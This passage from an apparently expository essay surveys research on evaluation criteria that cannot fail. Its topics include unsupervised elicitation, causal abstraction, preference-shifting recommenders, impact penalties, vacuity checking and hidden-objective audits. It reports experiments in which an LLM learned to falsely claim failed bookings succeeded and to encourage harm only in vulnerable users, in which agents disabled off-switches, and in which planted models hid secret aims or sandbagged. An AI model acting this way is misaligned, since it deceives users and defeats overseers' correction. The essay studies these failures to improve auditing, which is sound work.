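| Comparing chatbot responses (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5%, from human annotators | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | Not reported |

On the last task, human annotators scored only 60%, so the method brought out an ability that people could not have taught. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on ICM's labels. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

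These impressive results show that a criterion based on internal agreement can have discriminating power, but the logical rules do not explain most of it. A model that always chose the longer of two responses would satisfy the rules perfectly, since A and B cannot each be longer than the other, and its labels would be easy to predict from one another. Something else must make the model label by helpfulness instead of length.

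*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the model's earlier training. It defines a coherent set of labels as one that the pretrained model can describe briefly, so the method prefers labels that are simple given what the model has already learned. This suggests why simplicity helps here when it failed for Armstrong and Mindermann. They used a neutral measure of simplicity, whereas a pretrained model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people treat blunders as blunders. The model therefore already has something like normative assumptions, and the method works if those happen to match what the researchers want.

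Wen and colleagues tested a case where the model's idea of a better poem would not match the intended one. They asked the model to judge which poems were better, when the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. The labels could be as coherent as before and still judge the wrong quality. Wen and colleagues therefore want people to keep checking that a model interprets its instructions as intended.

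### When another feature stands out more

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test sets are too easy because truth is the most prominent feature in them. They built harder test sets and tried a range of methods on them, including CCS. In place of ICM, they used a method that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had earlier found that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

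When the prompt showed a character agreeing with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The loss seems to depend on how much the irrelevant feature stands out to the model. In another test, the task was to label politicians' statements as factually correct or incorrect, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

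Another problem in safety applications is that bad behaviour is rare. Canavan and colleagues used the methods to rank sequences of computer commands by whether they were malicious, after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe sequences. A method's score was the chance that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. No method that learned from the command sequences alone scored above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a small one.

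The methods also failed to show when a question had no right answer. They assigned about the same confidence to political opinions as to maths solutions when tested on a mixture of the two. Combining several methods helped only in some cases.

Some of these data sets are artificial, and the researchers did not test methods that retrain the whole model, such as the one Wen and colleagues used. The study's most important warning still holds. People most need unsupervised methods when they have no correct answers to compare with, and then a probe that tracks politics produces output as confident and consistent as one that tracks the truth. Canavan and colleagues call these silent failures.

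### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers encountered this problem decades earlier when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. An early answer was that an object runs a program if its physical states correspond to the program's states and occur in the order the program specifies. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that by this standard every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them.

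A rock warming in the morning sun is in a different exact physical state in each of four successive minutes. Suppose the automaton is a traffic light that goes red, green, red, green. If we define "red" as the state the rock was in during the first or third minute, and "green" as its state during the second or fourth, then the rock has gone through the traffic light's states in order. Other definitions would turn the same four minutes into the steps of a calculator. John Searle made a similar claim in 1992, that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If these claims were right, they would undermine the idea that having a mind consists in running the right program, because rocks would run that program too.

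David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an object implements a program only if it would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that didn't occur. A real traffic light would have behaved correctly if somebody had pressed the pedestrian button, but Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did. Chalmers also described programs as having states with several components, and required the object to have a separate part for each component. An arbitrary rock has almost no chance of meeting both conditions for a complicated program.

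Petroncini, in a forum note, thinks this reply overlooks a more obvious fault. Engineers decide which voltages in a processor count as 1 and which as 0 before anyone runs a program, and the rule is the same for every program. But to interpret the rock, one must already know the steps of the computation and then assign physical states to them, so the computation is in the interpretation and not in the rock. The philosopher Shagrir objects instead that even under Chalmers's conditions, one object can implement several different automata at once.

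### Mapping a network to an algorithm

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks now use a precise version of Chalmers's test, called causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm that might explain how a network solves a task, then check whether interfering with the network has the same effects as interfering with the algorithm. If this method could show that a model reached its answers by an honest procedure, that result would be strong evidence of safety.

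In a standard example, a network sees two pairs of shapes and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose the network sees two circles, then a star and a moon, and answers "no" because only the first pair matches. The researchers then run it on an input whose first pair does not match, copy the part of its activity that supposedly stores whether the first pair matches, and insert this into the original run. If the algorithm is the right explanation, the answer should change to "yes", because both pairs now count as non-matching. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted result.

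To do this, the researchers must know where the network stores "first pair matches". The information is usually spread across many neurons, so they train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and convert back. The alignment map is an interpretation fitted to the network, and the result depends on how complicated the map is allowed to be.

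Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart;
- at every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output;
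- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The conditions suggest how a map can achieve this. Each layer retains everything about the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can output activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires, because such activations always exist. The computation then happens in the map, much as it happened in Putnam's definitions rather than in the rock. Chalmers's requirement that counterfactuals hold does not prevent this, since the swaps are themselves counterfactual tests.

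Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test whether the arbitrary maps in their theorem can be found in practice. On the task with pairs, a non-linear map reached more than 80% accuracy on a small network with random, untrained connections. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a non-linear map, untrained models of every size they tried matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of swaps. Two small models that failed to learn the task even after full training could also be aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately. These networks don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the problem also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover.

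The non-linear maps also hid differences that simpler ones had revealed. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the algorithm was harder to find in the third layer of the trained network than in the earlier layers, but with non-linear maps it appeared almost perfectly in every layer. A language model showed a similar pattern over the course of training. It began to learn the sentence task after about 3,000 steps, and accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in line with its performance. But the algorithm could be found with the most complicated map at every stage, including before training began.

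Two results make this problem less severe. One proposed algorithm for the pairs task stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, though Sutter and colleagues think a more powerful map would have succeeded. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned how to handle particular names instead of how the model handles names in general. A map that works on inputs it was not fitted to is much better evidence, just as a code-breaker's key is more convincing once it decodes a second message.

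### Which mappings to allow

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that a claim about implementation is always relative to a class of permitted mappings. In the notation above, a researcher who claims that a network implements an algorithm has to specify M. They favour thinking about that choice in terms of prediction and generalisation. Most work in the field allows only linear maps. In a network trained on the pairs task, researchers could not find the algorithm by grouping individual neurons, but they could find it after a simple rotation of the activations.

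One argument for linear maps is that they are too weak to do much computing themselves. Another is that networks often seem to store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable stored non-linearly. But small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store those sequences non-linearly, and a linear test would miss this. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma because a narrow class of maps may miss what a network does, while a wide one lets researchers find whatever they were looking for, and there is no principled way to choose a class in between.

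Later work has tried to tighten the conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps of limited size, so that a representation has to carry a strong signal to count. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention doesn't show where in the network each variable is. To establish that, researchers must also assign each variable a separate group of parts.

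Requiring maps to be linear may not be enough to prevent false discoveries either. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link causally unrelated features inside a model so that together they imitate the variable researchers were looking for. Rotations were sometimes too restrictive to recover anything meaningful, but a more flexible kind of linear map made false discoveries more likely. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. English verbs do not agree with gender, so the error was obvious, but a false pathway that matched what the researchers expected would be much harder to notice.

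## Standards that the system itself can change

A system in use can change the world, including the people who judge its success, whereas researchers who choose an interpretation to fit a model leave the world unchanged. If success means that users are satisfied afterwards, a system can succeed by giving people what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

### A recommender that changes tastes

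Suppose a service recommends one video a day to Nora, who gives documentaries 6 points and angry political clips 1 point. Watching a clip changes her taste, and from the next day she gives clips 9 points and documentaries 2. Over two days, the service can recommend two documentaries, which suit her current taste, or two clips, which change it.

| Preferences that count | Serve: two documentaries | Shift: two clips | Better policy |
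|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (before the first day) | 6 + 6 = 12 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Serve |
| Final (after the second day) | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 + 9 = 18 | Shift |
| Moment by moment (at the start of each day) | 6 + 6 = 12 | 1 + 9 = 10 | Serve |

The moment-by-moment verdict also depends on how long the service runs. The first clip earns 5 points less than a documentary, and each later clip earns 3 points more than a documentary, so shifting is behind for the first two days and leads by 19 points to 18 after the third.

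In the notation C(x, s(x)), x is now the service's policy and s(x) is the taste that the policy produces. The policy therefore changes the standard without anyone at the company having to adjust it. If the service passes whenever it scores at least 12 points under Nora's final preferences, both policies pass, and the one she would have liked less at the start gets the higher score. A system that could shift tastes without limit would pass at any threshold.

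### Which preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general treatment of the problem. Researchers usually model a system's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward from a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. A transition function,

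T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

gives the probability of each next state of the world s and of the person θ, so the system's action a can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same video can earn different rewards.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Nora's situation is ambiguous because watching two documentaries is best by her old taste and watching two clips is best by her new one. Someone then has to decide which preferences count, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do so.

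| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Changing them can pay off, given enough time |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock them in, or make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping the person develop further, and can still reward harmful influence |
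| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, provided they develop as they would have without the system | May rule out almost every action |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, ignoring the future | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

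Fixing the standard at the start is a flawed remedy for two reasons. First, the system will preserve the person's initial preferences even if they are bad. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until a system exposes him to them. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he recovers. Second, the system can still change the person's preferences. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him until he becomes one, and he will then hate the life. The assistant has changed his preferences even though it gained nothing by doing so.

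Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, when only one change of preferences is possible and it is irreversible, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will make the change if the average reward afterwards is higher than any available without it. Nora's case meets this condition, since 9 is more than 6. But a system that considers only the next step may choose clickbait, which raises engagement today and loses the user's trust later.

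ParetoUD takes its name from Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the preferences in θ. Among these policies, the system must choose one that it cannot improve for one θ without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues worry that this is too cautious, because in Bob's case only inaction passes. Nora's case suggests that it can also be too lenient. If an empty screen is worth zero to her by either taste, two clips pass, with 2 points by the old taste and 18 by the new. The test only guarantees that the original Nora is no worse off than she would be with no recommendations at all.

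The analysis assumes that the system knows all the preferences a person could have and how they change. Carroll and colleagues reasonably take this to strengthen their conclusion, since choosing between preferences remains hard even with that knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having settled how to choose.

### Learning to change the grader

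These results describe what would earn the most reward, but training may not find it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had earlier tested when training does find it, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a program causes in the mix of inputs it later receives. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its readers or by making them more predictable.

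In one small test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by one point in the next. The researchers trained the program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it passed if it did not cooperate. Cooperating meant that it was improving its own future circumstances, which it was not supposed to do.

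The programs passed with ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs then failed, although the rewards were the same. Copies that cooperated tended to have better circumstances, so selection favoured them. Another common method, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs even without this selection, because the program's present choice was correlated with its previous one.

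The researchers also simulated a news service in which seeing a topic increased readers' interest in it, and readers who disliked the recommendations used the service less. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the small tests but did not work well for the news service. Krueger and colleagues built the effects on readers into the simulation, so the results are not evidence of how easily real readers change. They do show that a new training method can make a system exploit a measure that it did not exploit before.

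Language models can also learn to exploit user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, to please users simulated by other language models, which also rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model.

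In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This resembles Nora's case, because the advice changed the state of the person who then graded it. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. What these users wanted did not change, and the model hid the evidence that they had not got it.

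The researchers then tested a therapy setting in which only 2% of users were vulnerable, and only those users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An evaluator who sampled 50 users at random would have a 36% chance of meeting no vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰). The model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no worse than before training.

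Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's test scores. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The experiment had no real users, and the researchers concede that the smoking-advice setting was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter even if only a few real users give feedback of this kind. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company believed that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode is evidence that user approval can be a poor standard, though flattery can win approval without changing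 what users want.

More recent training methods can follow changes in preference closely. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes models trained on interactions with users who preferred particular writing styles. When the preference changed, the model abandoned the old style and adopted the new one. In another test, a model trained on three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, learned the later ones without losing the earlier ones.

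Following a user's latest preference is useful if users have changed their own minds, but a method that simply does this would also follow a preference that the model had created. The experiment did not test whether the model would influence preferences, because the researchers supplied them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which long interaction turns a system's own objectives into its users' wishes.

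### Teaching and advice

All education and good advice change preferences. A student who finds jazz dull may love it after a course, and few people would accuse the teacher of manipulation. Nora's numbers fit this student exactly if we replace the documentaries with pop songs and the clips with jazz. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story about the same mathematics can make an influence seem desirable. A formula that uses only these numbers therefore cannot distinguish teaching from manipulation.

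The difference depends largely on how the influence works. A good teacher gives reasons and evidence that the student can examine and reject, whereas the booking assistant relied on users not knowing what it had done. It helps to ask whether the influence would still work if the person fully understood it.

The person's earlier wishes matter as well. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, but then she asks for fast food. If she has simply reconsidered, there is a good case for respecting her new wish. The case is much weaker if the assistant eased her health worries because it had learned that doing so would make her more satisfied.

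Even when an influence is legitimate, the person's approval afterwards may be poor evidence that it did any good. The student's new love of jazz does not show that the course was worthwhile, since a charming teacher with nothing to teach might have had the same effect. An outside examiner could check whether the student now hears things in the music that he or she used to miss. A system passes by moving the standard if its score rises only because the person has changed and there is no independent evidence that the change was an improvement, as when Nora's clips went from 1 point to 9 without getting any better.

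Preventing all changes of preference would be a mistake. Krueger and colleagues often favour removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences over giving it an incentive to preserve them, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments. A system rewarded for preserving preferences would have a reason to keep such arguments from its users. But a system with no incentive to change people's preferences can still change them by accident.

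### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have also tried to discourage systems from making unnecessary changes to the rest of the world. They subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

reward = task reward − λ × (difference between the world and a baseline).

The number λ determines how much side effects matter. The baseline is the state of the world that counts as no impact. Researchers have mainly considered three baselines.

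| Baseline | State of the world for comparison | Can the system move it? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was when the system began | No | Rewards the system for stopping changes made by others |
| Inaction | As it would be if the system had never acted | No | Rewards the system for undoing its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | As it would be if the system did nothing at this step | Yes, with every action | Gives no reason to repair earlier damage |

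With a starting-state baseline, even the moving hands of a clock count as an impact. The inaction baseline excludes changes that would happen anyway, but can lead to what *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls "offsetting". Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as an impact. After collecting its reward, the robot can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

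The stepwise baseline removes this incentive by starting each comparison from the current state, which the robot's earlier actions helped to produce. The robot is still penalized for each step in a slow series of changes, but the altered world then becomes the new baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, so that the wind will knock over a vase. If the penalty takes future effects into account, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the robot then closes the door and saves the vase.

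Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing trivially has a penalty of zero, because inaction is compared with itself. This is harmless for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative that Kosoy proposed in 2021, in which the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. That would be a much safer comparison for a car with an alert driver.

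### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

A penalty also needs a measure of difference. In attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, the measure is how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. If ∅ means doing nothing, then

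penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ × penalty ÷ scale. The scale can be Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing first.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could expect 10 points for each after doing nothing. If an action breaks equipment and lowers one of these figures to 4, the penalty is 6, or 0.3 after dividing by the scale of 20. With λ at 0.67, this reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2. An action that raised the figure from 10 to 16 would reduce the reward by the same amount, because the penalty depends only on the size of the change.

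Counting gains matters when people want to switch an agent off. If the agent does nothing, it will be shut down and can then achieve almost none of its auxiliary goals, so disabling the switch greatly increases its abilities compared with inaction. A penalty for losses alone would not apply to this increase.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a different side effect to avoid. The full version, which looked several steps ahead, got the best possible outcome in all five. A version that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch, one with the inaction baseline put the rescued vase back on the belt, and one with the starting-state baseline interfered with a moving pallet. The researchers generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough. They suggest that many goals depend on the same things, so preserving the ability to pursue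 some goals tends to preserve the ability to pursue others, including the one the designers really wanted. The results are encouraging, but grid worlds contain few of the indirect effects that an advanced system could have.

### Effects through other agents

The formula measures only what the agent itself could achieve. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, explain Stuart Armstrong's 2020 objection that an agent might cause large changes through another system, or by persuading a person, while its own measured abilities stay much the same. The agent would get a low penalty because the measure attributes the changes to someone else. Similarly, a company that counted only the pollution from its own factories would miss the pollution from any production it moved to a supplier.

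The objection applies mainly to penalties on gains in ability. Acting through others doesn't help an agent evade a penalty that applies only to losses of ability. But Naiff and Goel note that under such a penalty, a very powerful agent could still do great damage without losing its ability to achieve its goals.

One proposed answer is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, which would directly penalise gains in power that help with the task. Critics reply that the agent might then do nothing or just pursue its reward, depending on λ, and that the penalty would no longer protect things unrelated to the task. Another proposal ranks deferring to people, keeping the off-switch available and telling the truth above a low-impact goal, so that safety does not rest on the penalty alone.

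Naiff and Goel also discuss measuring the state of the world instead of the agent's abilities. An earlier proposal was to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. This would count changes the agent made through somebody else as well as those it made itself. But someone would have to decide which features matter. If the measure were the amount of matter displaced, a tiny disturbance to the Earth's orbit, built up over a billion years, could outweigh the death of everyone alive. Choosing the features therefore requires some knowledge of human values, though perhaps not a full account of them. Naiff and Goel suggest that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large change.

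## How to detect a criterion that nothing can fail

Under the stepwise baseline, a robot that does nothing gets a penalty of zero, and the reason is clear from the formula. Automatic passes are harder to spot in most other criteria. Engineers who verify computer chips had the same problem in the 1990s and wrote programs to look for such passes.

In model checking, a program explores every state a design can reach and tests whether a specification always holds. Suppose the specification is "the device answers every request". If no request ever reaches the device, the specification holds because no request goes unanswered. Engineers call such a pass vacuous.

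In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that in the first runs on a new hardware design, typically about 20% of formulas were trivially valid. In their experience, this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the engineers' model of the device's environment. A formula about how the device responds to requests would be trivially valid if a faulty circuit blocked every request, or if the engineers mistakenly assumed that neighbouring parts never send one.

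### Replacing part of the rule

Vacuity detection looks for rules that hold and, as Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, put it, "can be strengthened without causing them to fail". In the notation of model checking, the rule about requests is

G (request → F answer),

where G means "at every moment" and F means "at that moment or later". The check has four steps:

1. Test the original rule. If it fails, the engineers have found an ordinary fault and can stop.
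2. Replace one part of the rule with "true" or "false", whichever makes the rule harder to satisfy.
3. Test the new rule on the same design. If it also holds, the part they replaced had no effect on the verdict.
4. Restore the original and repeat with another part.

| Part replaced | Replacement | New rule | Meaning if the new rule also holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The device answers" | False | No request ever arrives | The design never had to answer anything |
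| "A request arrives" | True | The device never stops giving answers | Requests make no difference to the device |

Beer's algorithm was fast but handled only a restricted set of rules. In 1999, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to more expressive logics and examined the parts of each rule more closely. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find many results highly informative and others meaningless. For example, a device that never receives a request probably has a fault, but a beacon that keeps sending its position whether or not anyone asks may be working as intended.

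In the rule "the model refuses every request that it recognises as harmful", replacing "refuses" with "false" gives "the model recognises no request as harmful". If that is true of a model, its pass is vacuous. It is false of the earlier model, which refused the 100 harmful requests it recognised and answered the other 900. Replacing the recognition condition with "true" gives "the model refuses every request", which is also false of that model. Both parts of the rule therefore affect the verdict, so the model passes the vacuity check despite answering 900 harmful requests.

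The ordinary check misses this fault because it was designed for devices whose requests come from outside, whereas here the model's own recognition decides which requests count. Evaluators can expose the fault with a different substitution, replacing "it recognises as harmful" with "independent reviewers class as harmful". If the pass then becomes a failure, the model passed only because it had decided which requests counted.

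Some faults can be detected before anyone builds a system. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues call a specification inherently vacuous if replacing one of its parts in this way leaves its meaning unchanged. One of their examples requires a device to grant access eventually whenever it is busy, and also whenever it is not busy. This only requires the device to keep granting access, so the condition about being busy has no effect. They prove that a specification is inherently vacuous exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously.

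A safety policy could have the same flaw. If one clause requires the chief executive to review every release rated high-risk, and another requires the chief executive to review every release with a lower rating, the rating doesn't affect who reviews a release. A developer could still break this policy by skipping a review, so inherent vacuity does not always make a rule impossible to fail. Inherent vacuity shows that part of the text has no effect, which matters if that part is the risk assessment.

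A computer can run this test on a specification in formal logic from the text alone. Safety frameworks are written in ordinary English, so people have to make the substitutions. Fisman and colleagues also mention a related method that alters the system instead of the specification. If the specification still holds after engineers damage part of a design, it does not cover that part.

### Five checks for rules in ordinary language

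The same ideas give a procedure for criteria that no computer can parse:

1. Describe a possible system that would fail.
2. Run the test on known-bad systems, and on untrained or random ones.
3. Judge one system by another system's standard.
4. Find out whether making a system worse can make passing easier.
5. Find out who can alter the standard after seeing the result.

The description of a failing system should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether a given system fits it. "A dangerous model" is too vague. "A model that gives a novice working instructions for a nerve agent" is better, if the developer accepts that such a model would fail. If the developer can answer every proposed failure with "that would only show it was the best we could expect", the criterion is trivial.

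Describing what would fail a criterion takes an hour, but it shows only that the criterion could fail something. To check whether it fails the systems it should, evaluators can apply it to systems known to be bad. The easiest to build are simple programs, such as one that answers at random or refuses everything. Untrained networks are also easy to build, and they exposed the flaw in the interpretability method that found a language algorithm in models that had learned nothing. Evaluators also need some systems known to be safe, to catch a criterion that fails everything.

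Judging each system by the standards set for the others reveals when a criterion is trivial because the developer chose the standard. For example, the developer of Ash, Birch and Cedar picked a limit for each system after testing it. Judging all three systems by all three limits gives nine verdicts.

| System and risk score | Ash's limit (25) | Birch's limit (30) | Cedar's limit (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
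| Ash, 20 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Birch, 29 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Cedar, 38 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The developer would have published only the three passes on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The three failures appear only after the swap. Judging the newest release by the oldest limit also reveals drift.

A changed verdict is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove a fault. An honest speaker would often look like a liar if evaluators judged the speaker's statements by somebody else's beliefs. To justify the different standards, the developer needs a reason it could have given before the tests.

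Evaluators can damage a system in one known way and score it again to find out whether worse systems pass more easily. If a model fails and a more dangerous version of it passes, the criterion rewards the danger. On the MASK honesty benchmark, for example, a model can raise its score by losing stable beliefs. Evaluators should also suppose that a rival releases something dangerous, because some criteria become easier to pass when the world becomes less safe.

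For the last check, an auditor needs records showing when the developer set the standard, when it first saw results, and who approved any change in between. The auditor also has to ask about scope and interpretation, because a developer can change how it applies a standard without changing the wording. xAI, for example, kept its 50% limit on lying but decided that the limit did not cover a coding model.

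### Auditing a model with a secret

Of the five checks, researchers have worked most on the one that uses known-bad systems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing about 50 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models favoured chocolate in recipes and film recommendations at the end of an answer, among other things. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases left out of the further training, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing the reward model.

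The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and its training data all discovered the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, the result can't show how much of the difference was due to access.

Later work gives some support to the idea that conversation is not enough. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from a different starting point. The original had sometimes revealed its aim when made to write the user's next message (1.2% of samples) or complete a text about "the assistant" (11.4%). The replica almost never did in either case. The researchers found an internal feature that became active when the replica exploited a bias, but they ran no blind audit, so they don't know whether the feature would have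 led a team to the replica's aim.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the secret. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent solved the original game in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling findings from many agents raised the figure to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on a new one. A second agent wrote tests for particular faults, and 88% of its runs produced a test that distinguished models with the fault from models without it.

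In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the evidence to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to Russia's interests or flattery of every user. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to complete, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

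How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. One tool made things worse. It altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but models then often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

AuditBench's scoring is generous because an investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so an investigator could accuse all of them without being wrong. AuditBench therefore measures how well an investigator finds a fault that exists, but not how well the investigator recognises a model without one, and discriminating power requires both.

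### Adding innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models and got a much worse result. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some capability tests. To confirm that these two were holding back, the rules required each to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

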